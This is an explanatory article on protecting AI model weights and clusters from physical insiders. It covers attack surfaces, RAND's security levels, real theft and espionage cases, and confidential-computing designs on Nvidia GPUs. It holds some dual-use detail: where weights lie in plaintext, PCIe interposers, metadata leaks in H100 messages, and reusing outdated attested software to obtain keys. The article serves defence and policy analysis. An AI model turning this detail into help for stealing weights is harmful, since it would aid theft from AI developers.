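# AI hardware as an asset to protect and as a means of protection, especially against insiders with physical access

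## What an AI cluster holds and who can touch it

Companies train and run large AI models on clusters. A cluster is thousands of specialised chips, wired together closely enough to work on one problem, in a building that supplies them with power and cooling. Hardware security for AI means protecting these machines from theft, spying and sabotage, partly by using the machines' own circuits. Much of computer security deals with attackers who come in over a network. It is harder to defend against a *physical insider*, a person whose job gives legitimate access to the machines and who misuses it, or whom someone else bribes, coerces or impersonates.

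Such a person would usually most want to steal the model's *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model without paying to train it. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

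### From the chip to the building

An AI cluster is built around *accelerators*, chips designed for AI computation. Most are GPUs, a type of chip first developed for graphics; Google makes its own kind, the TPU. Each accelerator contains many small arithmetic units, called cores, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them in the same package. This memory holds the model's weights while the model runs. The cores read the weights again for each step of the computation, so the memory has to be close and fast.

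Accelerators get their work from a *host*, an ordinary server with its own processor, memory and operating system. Host and accelerator usually exchange data over PCIe, the same kind of connection a desktop computer uses for its graphics card. Faster links (NVLink in Nvidia's machines) connect the accelerators within a rack, and a network of cables and switches connects the racks. According to Nvidia, one rack of its Vera Rubin generation holds 72 GPUs and 36 host processors. The company's list of the platform's new chips also includes a switch for the links between GPUs, a network card and a "data processing unit" that contains a 64-core processor. So a rack contains many small computers besides the ones that do the AI work, and a technician may have good reason to replace any of them.

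The storage servers are further out, and their drives hold the weights when nothing is running. Beyond them are cages, corridors, a loading dock and the staff. The company that owns the model often owns none of this. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that developers who serve models from rented accelerators control the software but not the hardware. It also notes that during training the weights change constantly and sit in a few tightly managed clusters, whereas once the model is in service, identical copies spread to many data centres and stay in accelerator memory for long periods. The number of people who could physically reach a copy therefore grows with the model's commercial success.

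### Where the weights lie unencrypted

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, gives the standard names: data *at rest* is in storage, data *in transit* is crossing a network, and data *in use* is being processed. Encrypting data at rest and in transit is routine. Data in use is harder to encrypt because a processor normally needs the unencrypted numbers to compute with them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by computing directly on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judged it not yet usable at the scale and speed needed to run a large model.

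In a deployment that encrypts its storage and network but has no further protection, a set of weights travels like this:

1. **Storage.** The drives hold ciphertext, and a separate key-management system holds the key. Somebody who pulls out a drive and pockets it has nothing readable.
2. **Network.** Encryption such as TLS, which also protects web browsing, covers the trip from storage to host.
3. **Host memory.** The host decrypts the weights to load them. *This is the first place they exist in the clear*, and anyone who controls the operating system can read them there.
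4. **PCIe.** The host copies the weights to the accelerator when the service starts. They cross the connection *in the clear*.
5. **Accelerator memory.** They remain in HBM, unchanged and *in the clear*, for as long as the service runs.
6. **Cores and links.** The cores compute on *plain numbers*, and when several accelerators share a model, pieces of it and intermediate results pass between them, also *in the clear*.

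Jain and colleagues argue that in an unprotected system, a spy who captures raw bytes at step 4 or 5 can use them with little difficulty, even without knowing in advance what they mean. Common AI software places weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order, which is enough to work out where each layer of the model begins and what its values are.

*Confidential computing*, which keeps data protected while a processor works on it, is meant to close some of these gaps. The host's processor encrypts its own memory, and the host and accelerator encrypt the data that passes between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to arrange this. In one, only the accelerator can obtain the key to the weights, and the host passes along ciphertext it cannot read. In the other, a protected area of the host decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator,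 so the host must be secure too and an attacker has more components to target.

Published accounts of step 5 conflict. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell generation introduced encryption of HBM, though its tests covered only the older H100. Jain and colleagues, writing nine months later, say that in both generations the chip restricts who may read HBM but leaves the data in plaintext, because decrypting on every read would be too slow. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) counts weights in GPU memory as protected but does not make clear how. The cautious assumption is plaintext. Even if HBM is encrypted, the cores must work on decrypted numbers, so some plaintext remains inside the accelerator's package. Jain and colleagues also say that most models in service run without confidential computing at all, so much of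 this disagreement has no practical effect on most deployments.

### Four terms

Every check that a computer makes on its own software relies on an earlier check. This chain starts at the *root of trust*, the part of a chip, with its built-in key, on which all its other security checks depend. The glossary entry *roots of trust* from NIST, the American standards agency, calls it "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". For example, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how the manufacturer permanently burns a different identity key into each Nvidia H100 chip.

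*Attestation* is a signed statement by a chip of what it is and what software it started with. The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document for internet engineers, describes three roles. An "attester" produces the evidence, a "verifier" checks it, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to hand over, say, the key to the weights. The verifier first sends a new challenge that the chip must include in what it signs, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as current.

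A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is the isolated area of a processor where confidential computing takes place. By the Consortium's definition, it must give some assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view or alter the data inside, or alter the code. Those parties can include the operating system, the administrators, the machine's owner and anyone else with physical access. However, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that present TEEs "were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries".

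A *side channel* is information that leaks through physical effects such as power use, timing or radio emissions. A burglar who watches an electricity meter can tell when the family is away without trying the door. The Consortium gives a cryptographic example, in which a processor works through a secret number one binary digit at a time, performing a doubling for each 0 and a doubling plus an addition for each 1. If the addition draws a different amount of power, a recording of the power supply spells out the secret digit by digit, although the encryption itself has no flaw. (The programmer can blunt this particular attack by inserting a dummy addition after each 0.)

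### The hardware as asset and as safeguard

An accelerator is worth attacking for at least four reasons: it has resale value, it holds weights, its computing time is valuable to anyone who can use it without paying, and its owner relies on it for correct results, which gives a rival a motive to corrupt them. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by a leader of an industry task force on protecting AI from states, especially stresses the last reason, because sabotage that is hard to detect could slowly degrade a competitor's models and waste its resources. This would appeal even to a country that had caught up and had no weights left to steal.

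These motives lead to different attacks. HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes, so someone who steals an accelerator gets an expensive chip but probably not a model. Someone who wants the weights has to work on a running machine, get hold of a key, or find an unencrypted copy. A saboteur only needs to change something in the cluster and doesn't have to take anything out.

The same hardware can also hold defences that software cannot override. Any program depends on the layers of software and hardware beneath it, and whoever controls a lower layer can get around protections in a higher one. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, if one component of an operating system isolates a program from the others, another component with equal privileges can switch the isolation off. If the isolation is built into the circuits, an administrator with every password still cannot remove it by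 typing commands. RAND says that, against capable states, the critical security assumptions "need to be implemented in hardware".

But there are layers below the circuits too. The chip sits in a package, on a board, in a rack, and all of these were made in a factory. Someone with a probe, or someone who copied the chip's key at the factory, may still be able to defeat a defence that no command can disable.

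### The people with physical access

The most obvious physical insiders are data-centre technicians, who routinely replace failed parts in live racks. Their visits are short but frequent, and nobody finds it odd when they open a server. In a *colocation* site, a building whose owner rents space to several customers, guards, electricians and cooling engineers can also enter the rooms, but they answer to the landlord, not the AI company. Vendor engineers come less often but bring more with them, including replacement boards, diagnostic tools and new firmware (the low-level software inside a component). The customer cannot easily tell a proper spare part from one that has been tampered with.

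Other people handle the hardware without entering the building. Couriers and warehouse workers hold machines before installation, when they contain no weights, and have hours alone in which to steal or alter them. Recyclers receive equipment at the end of its life and can exploit any drive or key that somebody failed to erase. Factory workers have the deepest access, since they make the chip and may handle the secret that becomes its root of trust. A corrupt technician endangers the racks within reach, but a corrupt person at the right point in a factory could endanger every chip in a batch, including those that customers later guard carefully.

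A remote intruder, by contrast, needs a software flaw or a stolen password, and must then move the stolen data out over a network that the defender can watch. RAND noted that frontier model weights run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice. Their size helps the defender less when the thief can use a portable drive. A system administrator has a legitimate login and may be able to read a host's entire memory, but works through software, which can record each action, require a colleague's approval or, with a TEE, block the administrator's access.

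A technician may have no login but can still unplug, swap, attach and measure hardware, without necessarily leaving a trace in the software's logs. For example, a technician could install an *interposer*, a device placed between a component and its socket to read or alter the signals that pass between them. But a technician can be in only one place at a time, has minutes rather than months to work, and may be on camera. Some of the work is also delicate, and Gu and colleagues note that opening a modern GPU package to probe the memory inside carries a high chance of destroying the chip.

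An attack may combine all three. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives a remote operator full control of the device it is plugged into. The person who plugs it in needs a reason to be in the room but no technical skill, which is a large part of why intelligence services are interested in cleaners and contractors.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Most later work on this subject uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report, which sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same definitions and extends the scale from model weights to research ideas.

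| Attacker class | Typical resources for one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3: likely stops them |
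| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | SL4: likely stops most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | SL5: could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most |

RAND places insiders in OC3, giving the example of a senior member of the research team acting with modest means. When a technician works for a state, however, the technician provides the access and the state provides the equipment, training and money, so the operation belongs in OC4 or OC5. An organisation that has reached SL3 has therefore addressed the threat from a disgruntled employee, but not necessarily from one recruited by a state. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders altogether, although RAND considered them one of the biggest risks to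 a system at that level.

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the top level. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated informally that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well below. In March 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which aims to make SL5 available to companies by 2028 or 2029.

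The experts whom RAND interviewed agreed about the lower levels but not the upper ones. A few thought that the SL3 measures would already stop anybody, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Those who think the attempt worthwhile hold four views on what the defence should rely on. The first, used in commercial confidential computing, is that chips encrypt the data and the building keeps out anyone who would attack the chips themselves. The second puts the building, the staff and the network boundary first, because people who never reach a machine unsupervised cannot tamper with it. The third is more demanding and calls for an accelerator that keeps its secrets even when the host, the cables and the person at the rack are all hostile. The fourth and most ambitious would apply the same protections against the owner too, so that a sealed chip could enforce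 agreed rules on the company or government that bought it, or prove that they had kept them.

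## What people with physical access have done and are expected to try

All four views assume that someone allowed near the machines will eventually misuse that access. The evidence for this is uneven. Thieves have stolen truckloads of AI hardware since at least 2024, and American prosecutors have brought several cases against employees over secrets or parts. But security planners worry most about someone secretly extracting weights from a running accelerator. There is no public example of this attack, and the case for expecting it rests on expert opinion.

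### Thefts from trucks and warehouses

*Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on an investigation by the American broadcaster NBC. Industry leaders and investigators told NBC that thieves had taken more than $100 million of data-centre equipment in transit since June 2026, and NBC identified about two dozen such thefts across the United States since 2025. In one, a driver rammed the unmarked police car escorting a trailer of server equipment to a campus in Fayetteville, Georgia. The trailer was found in a lot a few days later with $13 million of its cargo missing. A $10 million server rack bound for Texas disappeared after a similar collision, and someone had also interfered with a GPS tracker. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports a single loss of $38 million in Reno, Nevada.

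The thieves don't seem to be fussy about what they take. Sheriff's investigators near Chicago found two stolen trailers in June 2026, one with $300,000 of copper wire and about $1 million of data-centre equipment between them, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy*. David Warrick of Overhaul, a firm that manages supply-chain risk, told Rogelberg that the thieves belong to international syndicates, which sell to countries such as China, Russia and Iran that the United States tries to keep from buying AI technology. (The smuggling of chips that somebody bought openly is a separate and larger trade.)

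It is less clear how much insiders help. Warrick said that the gangs "have penetrated the supply chains at all levels", and mentioned drivers and warehouse operators, but gave no specific case. The timing of some thefts suggests that insiders may have helped. In December 2024, for example, thieves took more than $7 million of Nvidia chips from a California warehouse a day before their scheduled delivery. Across all kinds of cargo, the data firm Verisk CargoNet counted fewer thefts in 2025 than in 2024 but a higher average value, as one would expect if thieves had better information. They could also get that information without an insider. The FBI warned in April 2026 that criminals were breaking into shipping companies' computers and posing as legitimate carriers.

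Some thieves plainly have no information about the cargo. In September 2026, a crew stole two trailers, one with Nvidia's logo on it, from a self-driving truck company in Fremont, California, broke open the backs, and left. *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the trailer with the logo held sand, which the company used to imitate the weight of freight in road tests.

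The dollar figures call for some caution because several of the people who supply them sell protection against theft. Overhaul has tracked over $150 million of losses since it began counting, which is hard to reconcile with NBC's figure of $100 million since June unless most of the losses are very recent or the two counts cover different things. At $10 million a rack, $100 million is also only about ten racks, in a year when the world will spend $2.7 trillion on AI, according to one projection that Rogelberg cites.

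Access to the hardware matters more for model security than the money involved. A driver who would take a bribe to let a trailer be stolen might also take one to leave it unattended for an hour while somebody alters the firmware on the hardware inside. The owner would notice a missing trailer but might not notice the tampering, because the hardware would still arrive on schedule and be taken into the building.

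### Employees who took secrets

The best-documented insider case involving AI hardware is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises the evidence at trial. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents from Google's network to a personal cloud account. The documents described Google's TPU and GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned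 less than two weeks later.

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge said the evidence suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

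The theft counts stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding was sentenced to one year less a day and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. The State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

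Ding copied the documents using an employee's ordinary access and never needed to open a server. The copying went on for most of a year, although the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. A more careful thief might never have reached court, so the prosecuted cases probably overrepresent clumsy ones. How much harm the theft did is also unclear. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports the defence's argument that Ding never used the documents, transferred them or tried to sell them.

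The case is also hard to place on RAND's scale of attackers. Prosecutors described a man working for the benefit of a state, which would suggest at least OC4, while the judge saw a man hoping to make money from a state, which is closer to the lone insider of OC3. A company's security staff would have had to decide earlier than the court did, and with much less evidence.

Like Ding, the engineer Chenguang Gong took files. He transferred more than 3,600 from a company near Los Angeles, including technology for detecting nuclear missile launches and tracking hypersonic missiles. The US Department of Justice announced a 46-month sentence for him.

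The nearest example of someone allegedly opening the machines is a much smaller case. Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs* describes a government supervisor accused of removing processors, memory and hard drives from Homeland Security computers, replacing them with inferior parts and selling the originals online. The estimated damage was $105,800. These were office computers and the motive was petty, but a trusted technician planting a device in a rack would use the same alleged method of swapping one component for another that looks right.

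### No public case of weights taken from a chip

There appears to be no public case of someone stealing a model's weights by physically attacking an accelerator, its host or the connection between them. In 2024, RAND identified at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, "and arguably two", citing reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had shared its model files with outside researchers and Mistral had shared its files with an early customer. In each case, someone seems to have passed on a copy they were allowed to have.

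This absence is only weak evidence that nobody has done it. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. An interposer that only reads data can leave no record in the software's logs. A company that discovered such a theft would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an intelligence service could run the stolen model in its own data centre for years without anyone outside noticing. The leaks of 2023 and 2024 became known because someone put the files on the open internet, which a state would have no reason to do.

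The absence of public cases is still some evidence, but it is consistent both with states doing this skilfully and with nobody yet having found it worth the trouble. Public records can't show which is true, so we have to rely on the experts' judgement more than is ideal.

### What experts expect

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 *attack vectors*, distinct ways in which someone might get at a model's weights, and rates how feasible each would be for each attacker class from OC1 to OC5. The list has a firmer basis than the ratings. For every method that experts or the literature suggested, RAND's researchers looked for a successful real attack on some digital system. They kept the method if it met any of three conditions:

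1. They found public evidence that someone had carried it out.
2. Most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely. Several of the methods specific to AI entered this way.
3. Several experts testified that such attacks had happened but that the evidence was not public. This covered a small number of advanced techniques used by some states.

The listed techniques generally work against computers of some kind, but they may never have been used to steal weights. For techniques listed under the third condition, outsiders have to rely on the experts' judgment.

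The feasibility ratings are rounded averages of experts' estimates. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, six government security specialists and six people from the information-security industry. The experts saw the provisional scores, objected to some and argued about them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Two of the 32 were specialists in insider threats, and the breakdown has no separate category for people who attack hardware. A score for bribing a technician or probing a circuit board may therefore reflect few informed opinions. The ratings are best read as a rough ordering of attackers, especially because RAND describes its five classes as thresholds along a continuum.

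*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, and on a later workshop to refine the results. Participants ranked possible projects by importance and, separately, by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first in importance. Confidential computing ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof *secure weight module*, a sealed device that would run a model without releasing its weights, ranked eighth. An open library of security guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness, and neither hardware project made the top six. The agenda also recommends personnel vetting, which did not make the top ten for importance.

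These ranks measure how much the participants want the work done, not how likely they think a physical attack is. A participant could rank the secure weight module highly because an attack is likely, because it is unlikely but would be disastrous, or because nobody else is funding the research.

Some of the authors also have money at stake. Three of the twelve work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies and governments, and two of them are co-founders with equity. A fourth co-founded a start-up that monitors AI agents. The disclosure statement lists several recommendations that could bring these firms business, including standards for testing, auditing protocols and oversight of agents. It names neither hardware project, so the conflict seems to matter less for their ranks, fourth and eighth, than for some others. But Irregular's researchers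 helped design the interviews and the workshop that produced all the ranks. RAND gave its peer reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to check that design for bias.

The two studies also come from overlapping groups, which is a less obvious weakness. Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of Irregular worked on both. RAND thanked Vijay Bolina, Lisa Einstein and Nicole Nichols as experts in 2024, and all three are co-authors of the 2026 agenda. They may well all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

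### Cheaper ways to steal a model

Attackers may have little reason to open a server, because stolen passwords, software flaws and talkative staff are cheaper, work from a distance and don't require anyone to be in the room, where they might get caught. The record so far mostly supports this view. Ding used a login, and the models leaked in 2023 and 2024 got out through people who already had the files.

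Some rivals may not need the weights. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. This usually means asking a model many questions and training another model on the answers, so the attacker needs accounts with the service but no physical access.

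The usual argument is that physical attacks become more attractive as other routes close. RAND points out that most people who work with a model don't need to read its full weights, so a company can give them an interface that answers questions but doesn't let them copy the weights. Someone who steals a password can then get answers from the model, but not the model itself. Complete copies remain in storage, where they are encrypted, and in the memory of running machines, where they are probably unencrypted. An attacker who still wants the whole model therefore has a reason to get close to those machines.

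The cargo thefts are a small real example of attackers adapting like this. After shippers added GPS trackers and police escorts, the thieves interfered with the tracker and rammed the escort. The parallel is imperfect, because a stolen rack is worth $10 million to almost any criminal who can sell it, while few organisations can both use stolen weights and mount a delicate physical attack. But those few are the states in RAND's top classes, and cost is not their main constraint. An operation with a budget of up to $1 billion can afford to choose the route least likely to be detected over the cheapest one, and a probe on a wire usually leaves fewer traces in the logs than a login.

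The reply only works for a company that has closed the other routes, and most probably have not. In 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading AI companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. For them, the next dollar is better spent on accounts, software and staff than on sealed hardware. The sceptic's case is weaker on when to start, because a new chip takes years to design and build. If companies begin work on resistant hardware only after they have dealt with passwords and software flaws, they will leave the physical route open for years, just when attackers have most reason to use it. Attackers could turn to hardware even sooner if AI helps to write more secure code, which is one of the agenda's priorities, because they would have fewer software flaws to exploit.

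### What no chip can protect

Even perfect hardware would not protect all of a company's secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems materially better. A company can keep model weights, which are a very large file, in a few guarded places, but insights are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. A thief can learn some of them from a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The study identifies 44 attack vectors against them in nine categories. RAND had already made a version of this argument in 2024 to explain its focus on weights: a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many more people need to know it than need access to the weights.

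In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an engineer on OpenAI's product team with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room to capture confidential talk about the company's technology, as Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports. A court has ordered him to stay in custody. If the allegation is true, an insider at a leading AI company used his physical access to plant a recorder, which encryption on the company's accelerators could not have prevented.

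Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose *compartmentalisation* as the main defence, which means limiting where a complete insight exists and who knows it. On their version of RAND's scale, the first two levels mostly extend ordinary company practice. The third adds formal classification of secrets, controls on insiders and separated networks. The top two may require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication, and some of these measures would need government support and years of preparation. The top two levels would also slow research, because researchers make progress partly by telling one another what they have found.

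How much this weakens the case for protecting the chips depends on the thief. Someone who steals weights can use the model at once, but someone who steals only insights still needs the data and computing power to train one. A country short of chips therefore gains more from weights. A rival with a large cluster might prefer the insights, since it can also apply them to its next model.

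## The view that chips should encrypt and buildings should stop physical attack

With chips already on sale, a company can keep a model's weights encrypted until a chip is about to use them. The chips' makers, and the cloud companies that rent them out, want the hardware to shut out everyone who works through software, including the data centre's own administrators, other customers and any hacker who controls the host. They would rely on guards and locks to stop physical attacks.

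### Why divide the defence

One stolen administrator password may expose the memory of thousands of servers, while a technician with a probe has to attack them one at a time. On this view, chips should encrypt memory to protect it from attacks that can reach many servers at once, and the people who already watch the room should stop the slower physical attacks.

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* describes the intended result. Nobody with privileged access to the host, the network, the storage or the data centre should be able to see weights, keys or decrypted memory "through normal platform control". Each party has a job, and the hardware keeps each one away from things it doesn't need:

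| Party | Others rely on it to | It should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Define the approved software and protect the model | Access to the customer's systems, stored data or logs |
| Customer with private data | Decide what data may enter the service | Unencrypted weights or their keys |
| Platform operator | Keep the machines running and launch jobs correctly | Weights, keys or decrypted memory |
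| Key-release authority | Apply the release rules and keep an audit record | Control of the host or virtual machine, by default |

Data-centre technicians work for the platform operator, so under this arrangement they are trusted to keep the machines running but not to see what the machines are computing.

Supporters don't need to show that physical attacks are impossible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the Confidential Computing Consortium's goal of making reading someone else's data no longer "an economically or logically viable attack" for whoever owns or controls the machine. A locked room with cameras doesn't stop every intruder either, but it makes an attack more expensive and adds a risk of arrest. Encryption and physical security together may be enough to lead most attackers to choose another target.

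A customer who rents a server normally has only the cloud company's contractual promise not to look inside. Attestation lets the customer check part of that promise, an advantage that VentureBeat also stresses. The technology is also available now, in mass-produced chips that run most AI software unchanged. Nobody has yet built a fully sealed accelerator, so anyone who insists on one has to explain what companies should use in the meantime.

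### A confidential job, step by step

The usual arrangement needs an Intel or AMD host processor that can run a *confidential virtual machine*. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a real server with others. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system cannot obtain. The GPU then joins this protected area. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives Nvidia's outline of the process. Gu and colleagues filled in much of the detail for the H100 by intercepting messages between the chip and its driver, the software that operates the GPU.

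The job begins with a measured start-up. The operator switches the GPU into confidential mode and resets it. Several small processors inside the GPU start in a fixed order, and each must have firmware with a valid Nvidia signature. The GPU also *measures* what it loads by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit. Nothing is encrypted yet, including the firmware, which passes through ordinary host memory. This is acceptable because the firmware needs to be genuine but doesn't need to be secret.

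The GPU then blocks the host's usual ways of inspecting it. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the 16-megabyte window onto the chip's control registers, four bytes at a time. The share of reads that returned a nonzero value fell from 7.94% in normal mode to 0.02% in confidential mode, which still left 1,042 readable fields. Nvidia has not published what all of them do, and the researchers have asked it to.

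Next, the driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method that lets two parties derive the same key even if everyone can read their messages. From this secret an H100 and its driver derive 44 working keys, 12 for control traffic and 32 for bulk copying. They then encrypt with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects changes. For message number *n*, the sender computes

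(*C*, *T*) = Enc(*K*, *n*, *P*)

where *K* is the key, *P* the plaintext, *C* the ciphertext and *T* a tag that works like a signature. The receiver keeps its own count instead of taking *n* from the sender, and rejects the message if the tag doesn't match. Somebody with a recording device on the PCIe connection therefore can't read a message or change it unnoticed. Replaying an old one also fails, because the receiver's count has moved on.

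Encryption is of little use if the chip at the other end is fake, so the next step is attestation, in which the GPU answers the virtual machine's challenge with a signed report. The GPU derives the signing key from its built-in secret and the measurements of its firmware, and a chain of five certificates links that key to Nvidia. The checking software uses Nvidia's servers to check that none of the certificates has been revoked. It then compares the report's 64 measurements with the values Nvidia has published for that firmware and driver. The host processor signs a similar report about the virtual machine. At this point, neither the model weights nor the keys to decrypt them have been sent.

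*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the whole check took an average of 1.16 seconds for a virtual machine with one H200 GPU. The team ran the verifier on the same server, stored Intel's certificates in advance and skipped some checks that their pre-production system did not support, so the check would probably take longer in a real deployment. But it normally happens only once, when the service starts.

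A separate key service now decides whether to release the key that decrypts the weights. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the protected program creates a new key pair and puts the public key in its attestation report. If the report satisfies the policy, the service uses that public key to encrypt the weights' decryption key. The host relays the reply but cannot decrypt it. Up to this point, the weights have been on the host only in encrypted form.

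The virtual machine uses the key to decrypt the weights. They are now unencrypted inside the processor, but the processor encrypts whatever it writes to the memory modules beside it. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine encrypts the weights again with a session key and puts them in a *bounce buffer*, an area of memory that the host can also read. The GPU copies the encrypted weights from the buffer, decrypts them, and writes them into a protected region of its own memory.

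In an H100, the weights are stored in that region as plaintext, and the GPU protects them by blocking requests from the host and the PCIe connection. Published accounts conflict on whether this is also true of Blackwell. The cores also compute on unencrypted numbers, but they cannot access memory outside the protected region while doing so. The GPU disables its debugging port and its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. Most servers also have a *baseboard management controller*, a small separate computer that lets technicians control the whole machine remotely. In confidential mode, this controller can read only basic information about the GPU's health.

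The answer leaves by the same route. The GPU encrypts it and puts it in the bounce buffer, and the virtual machine decrypts it and encrypts it again for the user. This last step depends on the service's design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the user's encryption ends where traffic enters the provider's network, the provider can read the prompts and answers even though it cannot read the weights. When the job ends, the GPU destroys its session keys and wipes its memory.

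Outsiders have been able to confirm only part of this sequence. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the contents of control messages but leaves much of the information around them readable, such as each message's position in the queue. A hostile host could use this to follow the driver's activity, and perhaps to repeat or omit commands. Large transfers also took measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size. None of these leaks exposes the weights themselves, but the weights travel through closed parts of CUDA, Nvidia's main software for GPU computing. The researchers could see which keys CUDA fetched but not everything it did with them, so they rated the security of that path as unknown. The public still relies mainly on Nvidia's description of this step, which is the one that matters most to a model's owner.

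### Native support or a bridge

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the arrangement above *native support*, because the accelerator has its own encryption, isolation and attestation. Their alternative is a *bridge*, which connects a protected area of the host's processor to an accelerator that lacks these features or whose owner doesn't use them.

A bridge works by controlling what can reach the accelerator. For example, the processor might reserve certain cores for the protected program and let only those cores use the PCIe connection. The program could then write weights into a part of the accelerator's memory that nothing outside the accelerator can read. Treating a whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the protected area is simpler, but then a flaw in its operating system or in any service running on it could expose the weights.

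In both versions of the bridge, the weights cross from processor to accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the approach "not airtight". It might work nearly as well as native support against an administrator who types commands. But it offers no protection against a technician with an interposer on the PCIe connection, so the building's physical security has to prevent that attack.

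The security of both designs also depends on who controls the key service. The easiest choice is the cloud company's own service, but then an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit the policy and ask for the weights. The owner could run the service on its own machine, which removes that risk but requires the owner to build and secure it well. Or the service could run inside the TEE, so the key never leaves it. Meeting RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively means choosing this last option.

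Old software is another problem. If engineers replace a flawed version of the protected program but leave the old version in the policy, an attacker can start the old version on genuine hardware, pass attestation, receive the key and exploit the flaw, all without any hardware failure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a service needs to load weights, at least for especially dangerous models.

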